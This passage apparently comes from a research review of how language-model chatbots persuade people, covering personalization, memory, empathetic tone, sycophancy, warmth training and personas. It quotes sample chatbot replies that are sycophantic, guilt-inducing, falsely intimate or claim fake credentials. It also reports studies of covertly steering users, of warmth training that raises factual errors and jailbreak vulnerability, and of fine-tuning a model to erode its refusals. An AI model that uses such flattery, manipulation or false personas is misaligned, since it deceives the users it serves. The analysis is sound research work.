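Personalization is actual when the output depends on information about the user, and perceived when the user believes it does. Either can occur without the other. Horoscopes are the same for everyone with a given star sign, yet many readers recognize themselves in them, and a chatbot can write "especially for you" above a stock paragraph. If that claim changes the user's mind, the chatbot has persuaded them through a false belief it created.

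The reverse case is common in experiments. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial by Google DeepMind, separate from the company's manipulation tests, in which the personalized chatbots were instructed to be subtle. For a user known to like quiet places, the chatbot was to recommend the library as "a good, quiet spot to study" without mentioning that preference. Caffier and colleagues went further and told readers nothing about who had written their messages or for whom.

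The distinction matters for safety because the remedies differ. If actual personalization drives persuasion, restricting the model's access to personal data would reduce its influence. The restriction would do little if the effect came from users' belief that the message was written for them, because a model can claim this without any data. Experiments that hide the tailoring measure mainly the first effect. Those that use names and openly mention details of the user's life measure some mixture of the two, unless they add a group that receives a generic message described as customized.

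### GPT-4 against human debaters

The most striking figure comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024). They had 820 Americans take part in short online debates on 30 subjects, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side, whether or not they agreed with it. They had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for closing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far they had moved towards the opponent's side.

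The study independently varied whether a participant's opponent was another participant or GPT-4, and whether the opponent could see a short profile of the participant. The profile contained gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also instructed to use the profile to build compelling arguments.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with the profile had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without a profile (95% interval 26.3% to 161.4%). This difference therefore combines the effect of the profile with the effect of facing GPT-4 instead of a person. Without the profile, the odds were 21.3% higher for GPT-4 than for humans, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

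Odds ratios multiply, so one can divide out the first effect:

(GPT-4 with profile vs. human) = (GPT-4 vs. human) × (profile vs. no profile, for GPT-4)

1.817 = 1.213 × 1.50

The profile itself is thus estimated to raise the odds by about 50%, but this estimate is quite uncertain. A rough calculation from the published interval and the group sizes puts it near the border of statistical significance. GPT-4's advantage over humans was statistically significant only with the profile, but that doesn't show that the profile made the difference, because a significant result and a non-significant one can easily differ by chance.

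An increase in odds also sounds larger than the increase in the number of people persuaded. If 40 out of 100 people came to agree more with a human opponent, 81.7% higher odds would mean 55 out of 100, and 50% higher odds would mean 50. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from seeing the profile (p = 0.38), though that group had only 110 debates. Perhaps GPT-4 is better at using such details, or perhaps six demographic facts gave anyone little to use.

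### What happened to the 81%

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, cite the 2025 version of the debate study, where the figure is 81.2%. In their introduction, they correctly describe it as a comparison with a human persuader who had no personal data. When they plan their own experiment, they omit the human comparison and describe the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization", which also confuses odds with probability. In their discussion, they again refer to literature in which personalization raises persuasiveness by more than 80%.

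The slip had practical consequences. Dalmiere and colleagues used the figure to decide how many participants they needed, by converting the odds ratio into a standardized effect *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations:

*d* = ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33

That gave a target of 731 people. The better estimate of what the profile added is an odds ratio of 1.50, or *d* ≈ 0.22. Using it would have raised the target to about 1,600, because the necessary sample grows with 1/*d*². Even that estimate would have been a strange basis for the calculation, because the experiment mostly compared personalized models with each other.

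Dalmiere and colleagues wanted to find out which stage of training makes a model persuasive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on web pages about conspiracy theories, partly to overcome its remaining tendency to refuse requests. They trained a second version further on persuasive arguments. A third version also learned to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. They then randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues written by one of these models or GPT-4, or to a control group, and measured the average change in their agreement.

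| Texts by | Average change |
|---|---:|
| Control | 0.056 |
| Llama, conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama, plus preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Every model had the participant's profile, including age, education, politics and a value they had described in their own words. This is a good design for comparing training stages because personalization can't explain why the second Llama version persuaded people more than the first (*d* = 0.30).

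Control participants saw one sentence per issue, such as "The penny should stay in circulation," while the models wrote full arguments fitted to the reader. Each model's text therefore differed from the control in its reasons, length and personalization all at once, so no comparison with the control group can rule out personalization as a cause of the difference in persuasion.

On average, GPT-4 did no better than the control, a bare sentence. Dalmiere and colleagues say they could not reproduce the benefit of personalization found in earlier work, but their experiment had no unpersonalized GPT-4 condition, so it did not test that benefit. The result might mean that neither the argument nor the tailoring had any effect, or that the argument helped but clumsy tailoring put readers off. The result is also less clear than the averages suggest, because a supplementary analysis estimates that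 GPT-4 beat the control by 0.127 among people with middling initial views, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical averages.

### The same chatbot with and without personal data

To isolate personalization, a study has to compare a model that has the user's data with the same model without it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a large scale in their experiments on British political issues. They tried three methods:

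- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with data on the people in them: their ratings and explanations, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on all this information to choose whichever candidate reply would best persuade that particular person.

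Across methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The same models moved people by 8.5 points without personal data, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any study. By comparison, adding an instruction to supply facts and evidence to a basic persuasive prompt increased its effect by 2.29 points.

This is the best evidence available on the question, but the chatbots "without personal data" still talked with people for seven turns on average. If a user objects that a policy is too expensive, the chatbot can answer that objection without any profile. The 0.43 points are therefore the effect of knowing things about the user in advance, on top of whatever the model learned during the chat. Tailoring in the broader sense of answering what someone says could have a much larger effect, and may explain some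 of the advantage of conversation over a static message.

Why would advance knowledge help so little? Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization can only pay off if different people respond to different messages. Suppose a chatbot can use argument A or argument B. Half the audience moves 10 points after A and 6 after B, and the other half does the opposite. Either argument, used on everyone, has an average effect of 8 points. Perfect targeting achieves 10, a gain of 2. But if A moves everybody by 9 and B moves everybody by 7, the chatbot should always use A, and knowing the user is worth nothing. In general:

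gain = (average effect when each person gets their best message) − (effect of the message that is best on average)

Hackenburg and colleagues take their small result as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. But people might differ a great deal in what persuades them, in ways that age, party and a short written explanation don't reveal. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. In the example where the audience is split, a chatbot that guesses the right argument for only 60% of people averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 points, a gain of 0.4. A model with years of someone's messages might guess better.

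The debate study and this one conflict less than their point estimates suggest. If final ratings on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.43 points is a standardized effect of about 0.02, less than a tenth of the 0.22 implied by the GPT-4 debates. But the debate estimate is based on about 150 people per GPT-4 condition, and its uncertainty range extends almost to zero. The larger study should get much more weight, at least for political conversations of this kind.

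Other research on demographic targeting found a similar result. Salvi and colleagues describe an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 had people's demographic and political data. Its messages were broadly persuasive, but those tailored to the individual reader were not significantly more persuasive than the others.

### Generic messages and mismatched ones

How persuasive a tailored message appears can depend on what it is compared with. Matz and colleagues (2024) are usually cited for the view that personalization by language models works. They ran four studies with 1,788 participants, according to Dalmiere and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. Matched messages were generally more persuasive, even when readers knew that an AI had written them. The survey *Persuasion with Large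 Language Models* reports that the size of the advantage varied by trait and domain, and was larger for openness and extraversion.

Two features of this research may make the effect look larger than it would in a study of opinion change. First, many of the outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, though Akbulut and colleagues note that Matz and colleagues also measured willingness to pay or donate. Perceived persuasiveness is easier to raise than agreement, and the two diverged in the feminism conversations of the previous section. Second, the comparison messages included both generic messages and "unmatched" ones, which were written for somebody else, such as an advertisement for introverts shown to an extravert. An unmatched message may do worse than a generic one.

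Caffier and colleagues separated the two comparisons by testing matched, mismatched and generic messages together. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the other half. Personalized posts addressed the participant's own group, one of 24 defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, such as older, religious, right-leaning men. Falsely personalized posts addressed a different group. Participants could divide a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities.

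In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while falsely personalized posts raised less. The clear advantage of personalized over falsely personalized posts therefore came mostly from the harm done by false personalization. Without the generic posts for comparison, the researchers might have credited that advantage to personalization.

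The second experiment did find a gain. Personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The model's posts were reused from the first experiment, so the gain didn't come from the model getting better at tailoring. The human-written posts were new, and this time the writers addressed people like themselves and competed for a bonus. That may have made their personalized posts unusually good, although the analysis found no significant difference between human and model posts in how much personalization helped. Readers rated the model's personalized posts no higher than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and rated its mismatched posts 4.55.

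The penalty for a mismatch matters outside the laboratory because real profiles contain mistakes. A chatbot that wrongly infers that a user is religious may persuade them less than one that infers nothing. The average gain from personalization therefore depends on how often the profile is right. Experiments in which participants fill in their own profiles show close to the best case.

A comparison can also be too broad to isolate the effect of personalization. Caffier and colleagues cite a preprint by White and colleagues in which people donated more to charity after personalized conversations with a chatbot than after unpersonalized conversations on an unrelated subject. Only the first group heard a case for giving, so the difference would probably have appeared without any personal data.

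### Five days with the same chatbot

All of these persuasion experiments took place in a single sitting. Outside them, people return to the same chatbot, which may remember them, so familiarity and personalization grow together. The DeepMind trial set out to separate the two. For five consecutive days, its participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot, on subjects such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The 992 people in the final analysis belonged to three randomly assigned groups:

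- The memory group's chatbot received a growing summary of their previous conversations.
- The survey group's chatbot received a profile written from a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and life events.
- The control group's chatbot knew nothing about them and forgot each session.

Both personalized groups rated the chatbot as far more tailored to them and more aware of who they were than the control group did, but this didn't make them feel closer to it. Closeness rose by 0.15 scale points per session in the control group, or about 0.6 over the five days, and at nearly the same rate in the other two groups. The averages across sessions were 4.16 for the control group, 4.18 for memory and 4.22 for the survey. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness showed the same pattern. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives these changes more than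 personalization does.

The control group shows that the growing closeness should not be attributed to the chatbot's memory, a mistake an uncontrolled study could easily have made. The evidence that repeated exposure caused the growth is weaker, because nobody was randomly assigned to have fewer sessions and each day also brought a new topic and another round of the same questions. Nearly 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, and the analysis excluded them. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the results would make repeated contact look more favorable than it was.

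The trial measured closeness and advice-taking, not opinion change, so it bears on persuasion only indirectly. In one test that comes close to measuring persuasion, participants thought up unusual uses for a household object after the last session while an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The personalized groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group, but the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027, without correction for multiple tests). If that result holds up, it looks more like reasonable trust than a loss of judgment.

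Memory may also lead users to disclose more, giving the chatbot more material for later tailoring. In all groups, people revealed more about themselves as the days went on, but the number of personal disclosures per conversation grew faster in the memory group. Participants' own ratings of how intimate their conversations were did not show this difference, so users may not notice that they have become more open. Whether this would eventually make the chatbot more persuasive is unknown, and five days is a short time to test it.

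Personalization can also change how people see a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues describe a longitudinal experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which access to earlier chats made people more inclined to regard the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. It didn't make the chatbot more appealing or affect users' social and emotional health.

### Differences that came with the personalization

After the trial's first session, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know things about a user too early.

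This can't explain the memory group's gap in the first session, when its chatbot had no memories yet and differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and suggest that the instructions may explain the gap. The personalized chatbots had been told, among other things, that very few of their responses should be generic. A model given that instruction but no information about the user may well behave oddly. The reported trends imply that by the last day the survey group's gap had halved, to about 0.19, while the memory group's had shrunk only to about 0.26, even though its chatbot then had four days of memories.

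In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers saw the model escalate the emotional content of conversations. They then changed its instructions to limit this, and report doing so in every condition. This was sensible because a chatbot that knows about someone's divorce has more emotional material to use, and the resulting difference in intensity could have been mistaken for an effect of personalization. The change also limits the finding on closeness to chatbots with similar restrictions. Memory might matter more in a companion app that encourages emotional intensity.

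However, the prompts printed in the paper don't quite match this account. The prompt for the personalized chatbots includes instructions to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, and to avoid catastrophizing or projecting emotions onto the user. The control chatbot's prompt has no such instructions. If the study used the prompts as printed, the groups differed in emotional tone as well as in personal data, and tone could have contributed to the gap in advice-taking or hidden a difference in closeness.

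## Empathetic response policies: tone, validation and their effect on persuasion

A chatbot's emotional tone often comes from an empathetic response policy, a standing instruction or trained tendency to acknowledge feelings, validate the user or speak warmly. The DeepMind trial's instruction to match the user's emotional intensity could be part of such a policy.

The best evidence suggests that a sympathetic manner improves people's opinion of the speaker more than it increases their agreement with the message. Still, people may lower their guard when a chatbot is kind to them. Training a model to be warm can also change the factual claims it makes, which makes the effect of warmth harder to isolate.

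### What the policy tells a model to do

A model with an empathetic response policy might name a feeling ("you sound worried") or validate it by treating it as understandable ("most people would be, in your place"). It might ask whether the user wants suggestions or would rather just talk before it gives advice. It might also use warm language, with informal words and "we" where a colder model would write "you". These behaviours can occur separately, so a chatbot might ask permission before every piece of advice but still use formal, impersonal language.

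Developers have published aims of this kind. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes the words "empathetic" and "engaging" from OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and "warm relationship" from Anthropic's 2024 article on Claude's character. The wording may have changed since. "Engaging" is a different aim from "empathetic", because a model can hold someone's attention without regard for how they feel.

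Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Warmth therefore depends on how users perceive the model's behavior, and a model that follows its empathetic response policy perfectly can still seem cold or fake.

### One reply in five versions

Suppose Maria, the bus driver from the screening example, tells the chatbot that she is scared of what the test might find, but that she feels fine and so probably doesn't need it. Here are five possible replies.

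| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Bowel cancer often causes no symptoms at first, so feeling well is not a reason to skip the test." |
| Empathetic | "It makes sense to be scared of what a test might find. Bowel cancer often causes no symptoms at first, so feeling well is not a reason to skip the test." |
| Sycophantic | "You know your own body better than anyone. If you feel fine, you're probably right that you don't need it." |
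| Emotional appeal | "Bowel cancer often causes no symptoms at first. Imagine your children learning that the test was in your kitchen drawer all along." |
| Relationship-seeking | "I've been thinking about you all day. Whenever you're frightened, come and talk to me first. And please do the test, for me." |

The empathetic reply makes the same factual point as the plain one and adds that her fear makes sense, which is true whether or not she is ill. The sycophantic reply validates her mistaken conclusion. A practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether the reply's substance changes to suit the user.

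That check is harder to apply when there is no fact to get wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you," which contradicts the user and flatters them at the same time. Telling someone that their anger is understandable can also turn into telling them that what they did in anger was justified, and a rater may not be able to tell the two apart.

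Empathy responds to a feeling the user already has, whereas an emotional appeal creates a feeling to support an argument. The appeal to Maria's children would probably count as an appeal to guilt, which is on Google DeepMind's list of manipulative cues. The relationship-seeking reply encourages her to depend on the chatbot and is deceptive, because the chatbot has not been thinking about her all day. A model with a vague instruction to "be caring" might produce any of these, so an experimenter who only checks whether users found the chatbot caring can't tell which one they tested.

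### How sympathy might help or hurt an argument

People who expect criticism may spend a conversation defending themselves instead of considering what the other person says. Itzchakov (2025) notes that conversations across party lines can make people defensive and reinforce extreme attitudes, and proposes that attentive, understanding and non-judgmental listening might prevent this. Sympathy might also raise trust. It might get Maria to disclose her real reason for avoiding the test, which the chatbot could then address, or it might keep her talking longer, which leaves time for more arguments.

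Empathy could also make a response less persuasive. A sympathetic opening takes up space that could have gone to another argument. Users may interpret a gentle tone as a lack of expertise, or wonder what a company wants from them when its chatbot says it cares.

Empathy could make a chatbot more persuasive by encouraging people to disclose information it can use. This effect seems fairly weak, since personal data made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots little more persuasive. But a reason someone reveals in conversation may be more useful than the answers in a profile.

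There is some evidence that sympathy displaces content. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the average reply shrank by 16%, from 877 to 734 characters. They did not count arguments, but shorter replies with more warm phrases probably contain fewer. The claim that warmth makes a chatbot seem less competent has less support. In the tenant-law experiment described below, people found the empathetic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one.

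### Better liked but no more persuasive

The clearest test of the defensiveness and trust routes involved human persuaders. In *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorized immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. They measured attitudes straight after the conversation and again five weeks later.

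The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change lasted. Listening improved people's perceptions of the canvasser and made them process the conversation more, but it did not make the story more persuasive. *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity, reports that listening also reduced defensiveness, but the study's abstract mentions defensiveness only as a reason to expect an effect.

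Listening is supposed to persuade partly by making the listener more likable and by prompting careful thought. Here, it did both without changing more minds. So a survey showing that users trust a warm chatbot more doesn't establish that the chatbot persuades them more.

The result may not carry over to chatbots. Even the canvassers without listening instructions were people giving someone their attention on a video call, so the experiment tested what especially good listening adds to an ordinary conversation. People may feel less cared for by a chatbot at the start, so it may have more to gain from listening well. *Does Listening Really Change Minds*, Hebrew University's press release about the study, limits its conclusion to deeply held political attitudes. Maria's reluctance to take a test may be easier to influence.

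In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024) asked 277 Chicago residents to seek advice on a problem with a landlord. Participants used an empathetic chatbot, a neutral one or a page of frequently asked questions. The researchers made some participants in each condition angry beforehand, which resulted in six groups of about 46 people each.

The two chatbots followed the same legal logic but differed in ten features of their language, so the quality of the advice did not vary with tone. The neutral chatbot wrote "This problem can be solved", while the empathetic one wrote "We can solve this together". The empathetic chatbot also referred to "your deposit" instead of "the deposit", thanked users for information, asked about their feelings and sometimes told them "We truly care about you and your experiences."

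Both calm and angry participants found the empathetic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. Calm participants also trusted it much more, but angry participants trusted it less. This is an interaction in the sense used in the first section. An experiment with equal numbers of calm and angry participants might have reported no average effect on trust, even though empathy affected trust in both groups.

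The reversal is consistent with people suspecting the machine's motives. A tenant who is furious about a lost deposit may feel insulted when a machine claims to care about them. But they may also just want the answer sooner, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show which of the ten features mattered, since they all changed together, though "We truly care about you" is more likely to offend than "Your deposit".

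Brunswicker and colleagues measured trust, helpfulness and mental effort, so their results don't show whether the empathetic chatbot would have changed anyone's mind. Given the canvassing experiment's results, we shouldn't assume that the calm tenants' extra trust would have made them easier to persuade.

### Emotional arguments

Emotion can also be part of the argument itself. To study this, Chen and Eger (2025) collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness*. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of an issue, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the plain one to be more emotional, while keeping their meaning.

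Chen and Eger asked raters to compare an emotional argument with a plain one and choose the more convincing, or call it a tie. The raters then judged the pair again with one or both arguments rewritten. If the emotional argument won at first but its calmer version lost or tied, the emotion had helped. Chen and Eger never asked raters to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because raters might then apply their views on whether emotion should count.

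The rewriting preserved the content well. Raters gave 50 sampled pairs an average similarity score of 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. Comparisons of emotional intensity confirmed that the rewrites also changed the emotion in the intended direction.

Judgments of convincingness stayed the same in about 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the set of arguments. In the rest, the effect of emotion varied by subject. In the three sets from parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In a set from an online debate portal, it helped in about 18% of comparisons and hurt in about as many. In a German set on subjects such as health, law and finance, it helped in 14% of comparisons and hurt in 30%. Chen and Eger suggest that those subjects call for more factual evidence.

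Some verdicts would have changed without any change in emotion, because a rater who can't decide between two arguments may answer differently the second time. If neither argument has a clear lead, this noise should push in both directions about equally. The difference between the "helped" and "hurt" percentages is therefore more informative than either one alone. An unchanged verdict is also weak evidence that emotion had no effect, since an argument can become somewhat more convincing and still lose.

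The study is about emotional appeals, not empathy. GPT-4o changed the emotional intensity of arguments, such as one about refugees, but it had no information about readers' feelings and didn't respond to them. Raters chose the more convincing of two arguments but didn't report whether either had changed their opinion.

### A prejudice study that bundles empathy with everything else

Studies that measure opinions often combine empathy with other features. "Deep canvassing", for example, is political canvassing through structured, non-judgmental conversations in which people share personal stories. Field experiments have found that it can reduce prejudice for months. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tried to approximate it with GPT-4o.

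Researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with a chatbot for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The chatbot then framed its case in terms of the values that mattered most to the participant. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question. A week later, much of the gain had disappeared.

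The chatbot was supposed to encourage empathy for transgender people, adapt to the participant's concerns and match their values, while also presenting arguments. The control group got none of this. The design can therefore show that the whole package worked for a short time, but not how much empathy contributed. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for moral matching, since no group received a generic or unmatched conversation. They found that better-matched conversations were associated with larger changes, but they did not assign match quality at random, and cooperative participants might have been easier to match.

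The conversation also affected who stayed in the study. In the first wave, 12.2% of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Suppose the extra 10.7% would have scored one standard deviation below their group's average. Losing them would raise the remaining members' average by 0.107 / 0.893 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than the smallest reported effect. Crabtree and colleagues had measured everyone's initial attitudes, and their results held up when they adjusted for the dropouts in several ways. The adjustments can't fully rule out that people left because the conversation annoyed them.

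There is reason to doubt that the empathetic elements caused most of the persuasive effect. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots given a deep-canvassing prompt were less persuasive than those given a basic prompt to persuade. *Personalized to Persuade* separates the effect of a warm manner from that of tailoring by varying warmth and contextualization independently.

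### Validation without the facts

Sycophancy research offers a better way to separate tone from content, because a reply can agree with the user coldly or disagree warmly. Cheng and colleagues tested all four combinations of agreement and warmth with 804 people. Participants imagined being in a dispute in which they had behaved badly, according to an online community. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the community, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

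Endorsement raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.07 scale points (95% interval 1.75 to 2.39), or about 62%. It also made them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Style had no significant effect on either outcome and did not change the effect of endorsement.

The statistically insignificant result for style is fairly informative. The same 804 people provided both comparisons, so if the groups were of similar size, the estimate for style had about the same margin of error as the one for endorsement, roughly a third of a point. The study could have missed a small effect of warmth, but an effect anywhere near 2 points is very unlikely.

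The warm style included emotion, informality and personal connection, which overlaps with an empathetic policy but doesn't cover all of it. Participants also read only a single reply to somebody else's dispute. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns, and a sycophantic chatbot again made them more certain they were right, this time by 1.03 points. That experiment did not vary the style, so it can't show whether warmth matters more when people discuss their own conflicts.

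Sycophancy has at least two parts: telling users that they are right and supplying facts that support them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first two, chatbots instructed to validate people's views on subjects such as gun control and immigration made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The third experiment separated the two parts of sycophancy.

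The third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) involved 1,183 people and models from three developers. Some participants talked with a chatbot that agreed with them and gave facts about the topic, and others with one that only validated them. The researchers split the disagreeing chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts were the main source of the increases in extremity and certainty, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

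As with canvassing, the content changed attitudes and the pleasant manner changed how people felt about the encounter. The study was still an unreviewed preprint when Hedrih described it in January 2026. It also tested validation of political opinions, which is closer to flattery than to telling a frightened person that her fear makes sense.

Facts can have this effect even when all of them are true. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or that they are getting shorter. Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that a policy works, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. The chatbot offers three supporting facts, and the user takes each of them to be twice as likely to turn up if the policy works. The odds become

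1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

which corresponds to a probability of 92%. But if the chatbot would have found three supporting facts in either case, finding them is no evidence at all, and the user should have stayed at 60%. The error comes from mistaking a selection for a fair sample. Rathje and colleagues found that people make a similar mistake about the chatbots themselves, seeing the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

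Validation could still affect persuasion indirectly, by making people want to talk with a chatbot more often. Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk with them over the disagreeable ones. Outside an experiment, people who enjoy a chatbot can return to it every day, and it can present one-sided facts in each conversation. A study with one conversation per person would not measure this effect.

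### When training for warmth changes the facts

Training a model to be warm may change what it says as well as its tone, although this section has so far treated the two as things an experimenter can vary separately. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, and compared each with its original version.

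The test questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions and should not be taken as the average.

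The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models' when the user's message expressed sadness, and 5.24 points higher when it expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees.

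Ibrahim and colleagues then tested several other explanations:

- The models had not generally become less capable. With one exception, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- Shorter replies were not the main cause, because the gap was still 6.99 points after adjustment for length.
- The training procedure alone did not explain the errors. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style had error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals.

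Ibrahim and colleagues note that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Still, there is good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors. The researchers suggest that warmth and a reluctance to contradict people go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other.

This creates a further confound for tests of persuasion. Suppose researchers want to know whether warmth helps a chatbot correct false beliefs, and they compare a warmth-trained model with its original. A reply that corrects the user moves them 10 points towards the truth, and one that endorses the false belief moves them 5 points away from it. The original model endorses the belief in 20% of conversations. The warm one does so in 31%, a difference borrowed from the 11-point rise in errors. The average movement towards the truth is then:

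- original model: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = 7 points
- warm model: 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 5 = 5.35 points

In this example, warmth seems to reduce persuasion by 1.65 points, although the friendly tone had no effect. If the tone had added 1.65 points, the two effects would have cancelled out and the study would have found no effect. The bias can also make warmth seem more persuasive than it is. If a chatbot argues for something the user already half believes, a model more willing to agree may look more persuasive, and the researchers may attribute this to its friendly tone.

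Adjusting for the number of errors in each transcript would solve only part of the problem, because accuracy, like trust, is a mediator here and was not randomly assigned. Users in conversations with more errors may have started with more false beliefs or been more upset. Since the gap was widest for sad users, the confound may be largest in the conversations where empathy is of most interest.

Instructing a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, as training it to be warm does. Ibrahim and colleagues put warm instructions in the system prompts of three of the models and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than with training. When the question included a false belief, performance fell by up to 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. Accurate training examples don't seem to be enough to prevent the losses either. GPT-4o was instructed not to change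 the content of the examples, but the trained models were still less accurate on new questions.

Warmth training may not always have this side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024, and don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same result. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, try a similar approach to a different side effect. They report that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and ask whether the cause is warmth itself or the way developers build the training data. Their alternative data pairs disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies, which gives the model examples of staying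 friendly under pressure.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The two results may differ because of the training data, the models or the tests. Two chatbots that users find equally warm may differ in accuracy and in how easily they give in to users, so a persuasion result for one may not hold for the other.

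## Persona: the character a model presents and the profile of a simulated user

Warmth is one part of the character, or persona, that a chatbot presents to users. A persona can also include a job, a personality, political opinions or a claim to be human. Researchers who study AI persuasion also use the word for the written profile of an imaginary user whom a second language model plays in a test. A chatbot's persona may be one of the reasons people change their minds, while a simulated user's profile stands in for those people and so affects what the test measures.

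### Who seems to be speaking

Suppose the health service's chatbot tells Maria that bowel cancer often causes no symptoms at first. She may take this more seriously if the chatbot adds, "I've been a cancer nurse for twenty years." That sentence is a source cue, which gives information about who is speaking rather than about cancer. People rely on such cues because they can't check every claim. The cue is useful evidence if a nurse really is typing, but it is deception if a developer told a language model to write it, even though the claim about symptoms is true.

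Many personas deceive nobody. A user who asks a chatbot to argue like a pirate knows it is playing a role. Other personas mislead people about the chatbot's aims without inventing credentials. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) prompted a chatbot to be an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to push the user's rating of an immoral act in a set direction without saying so. A user who believes the coach is neutral has less reason to question its arguments.

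A persona is hard to study because it changes both who users think is speaking and what the model writes. A model told to be an expert, for example, may also supply more facts. One solution is to keep the text the same and change only the label. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people found a language model's pro-vaccination messages more persuasive than human-written ones, unless a label clearly identified the messages as AI-generated.

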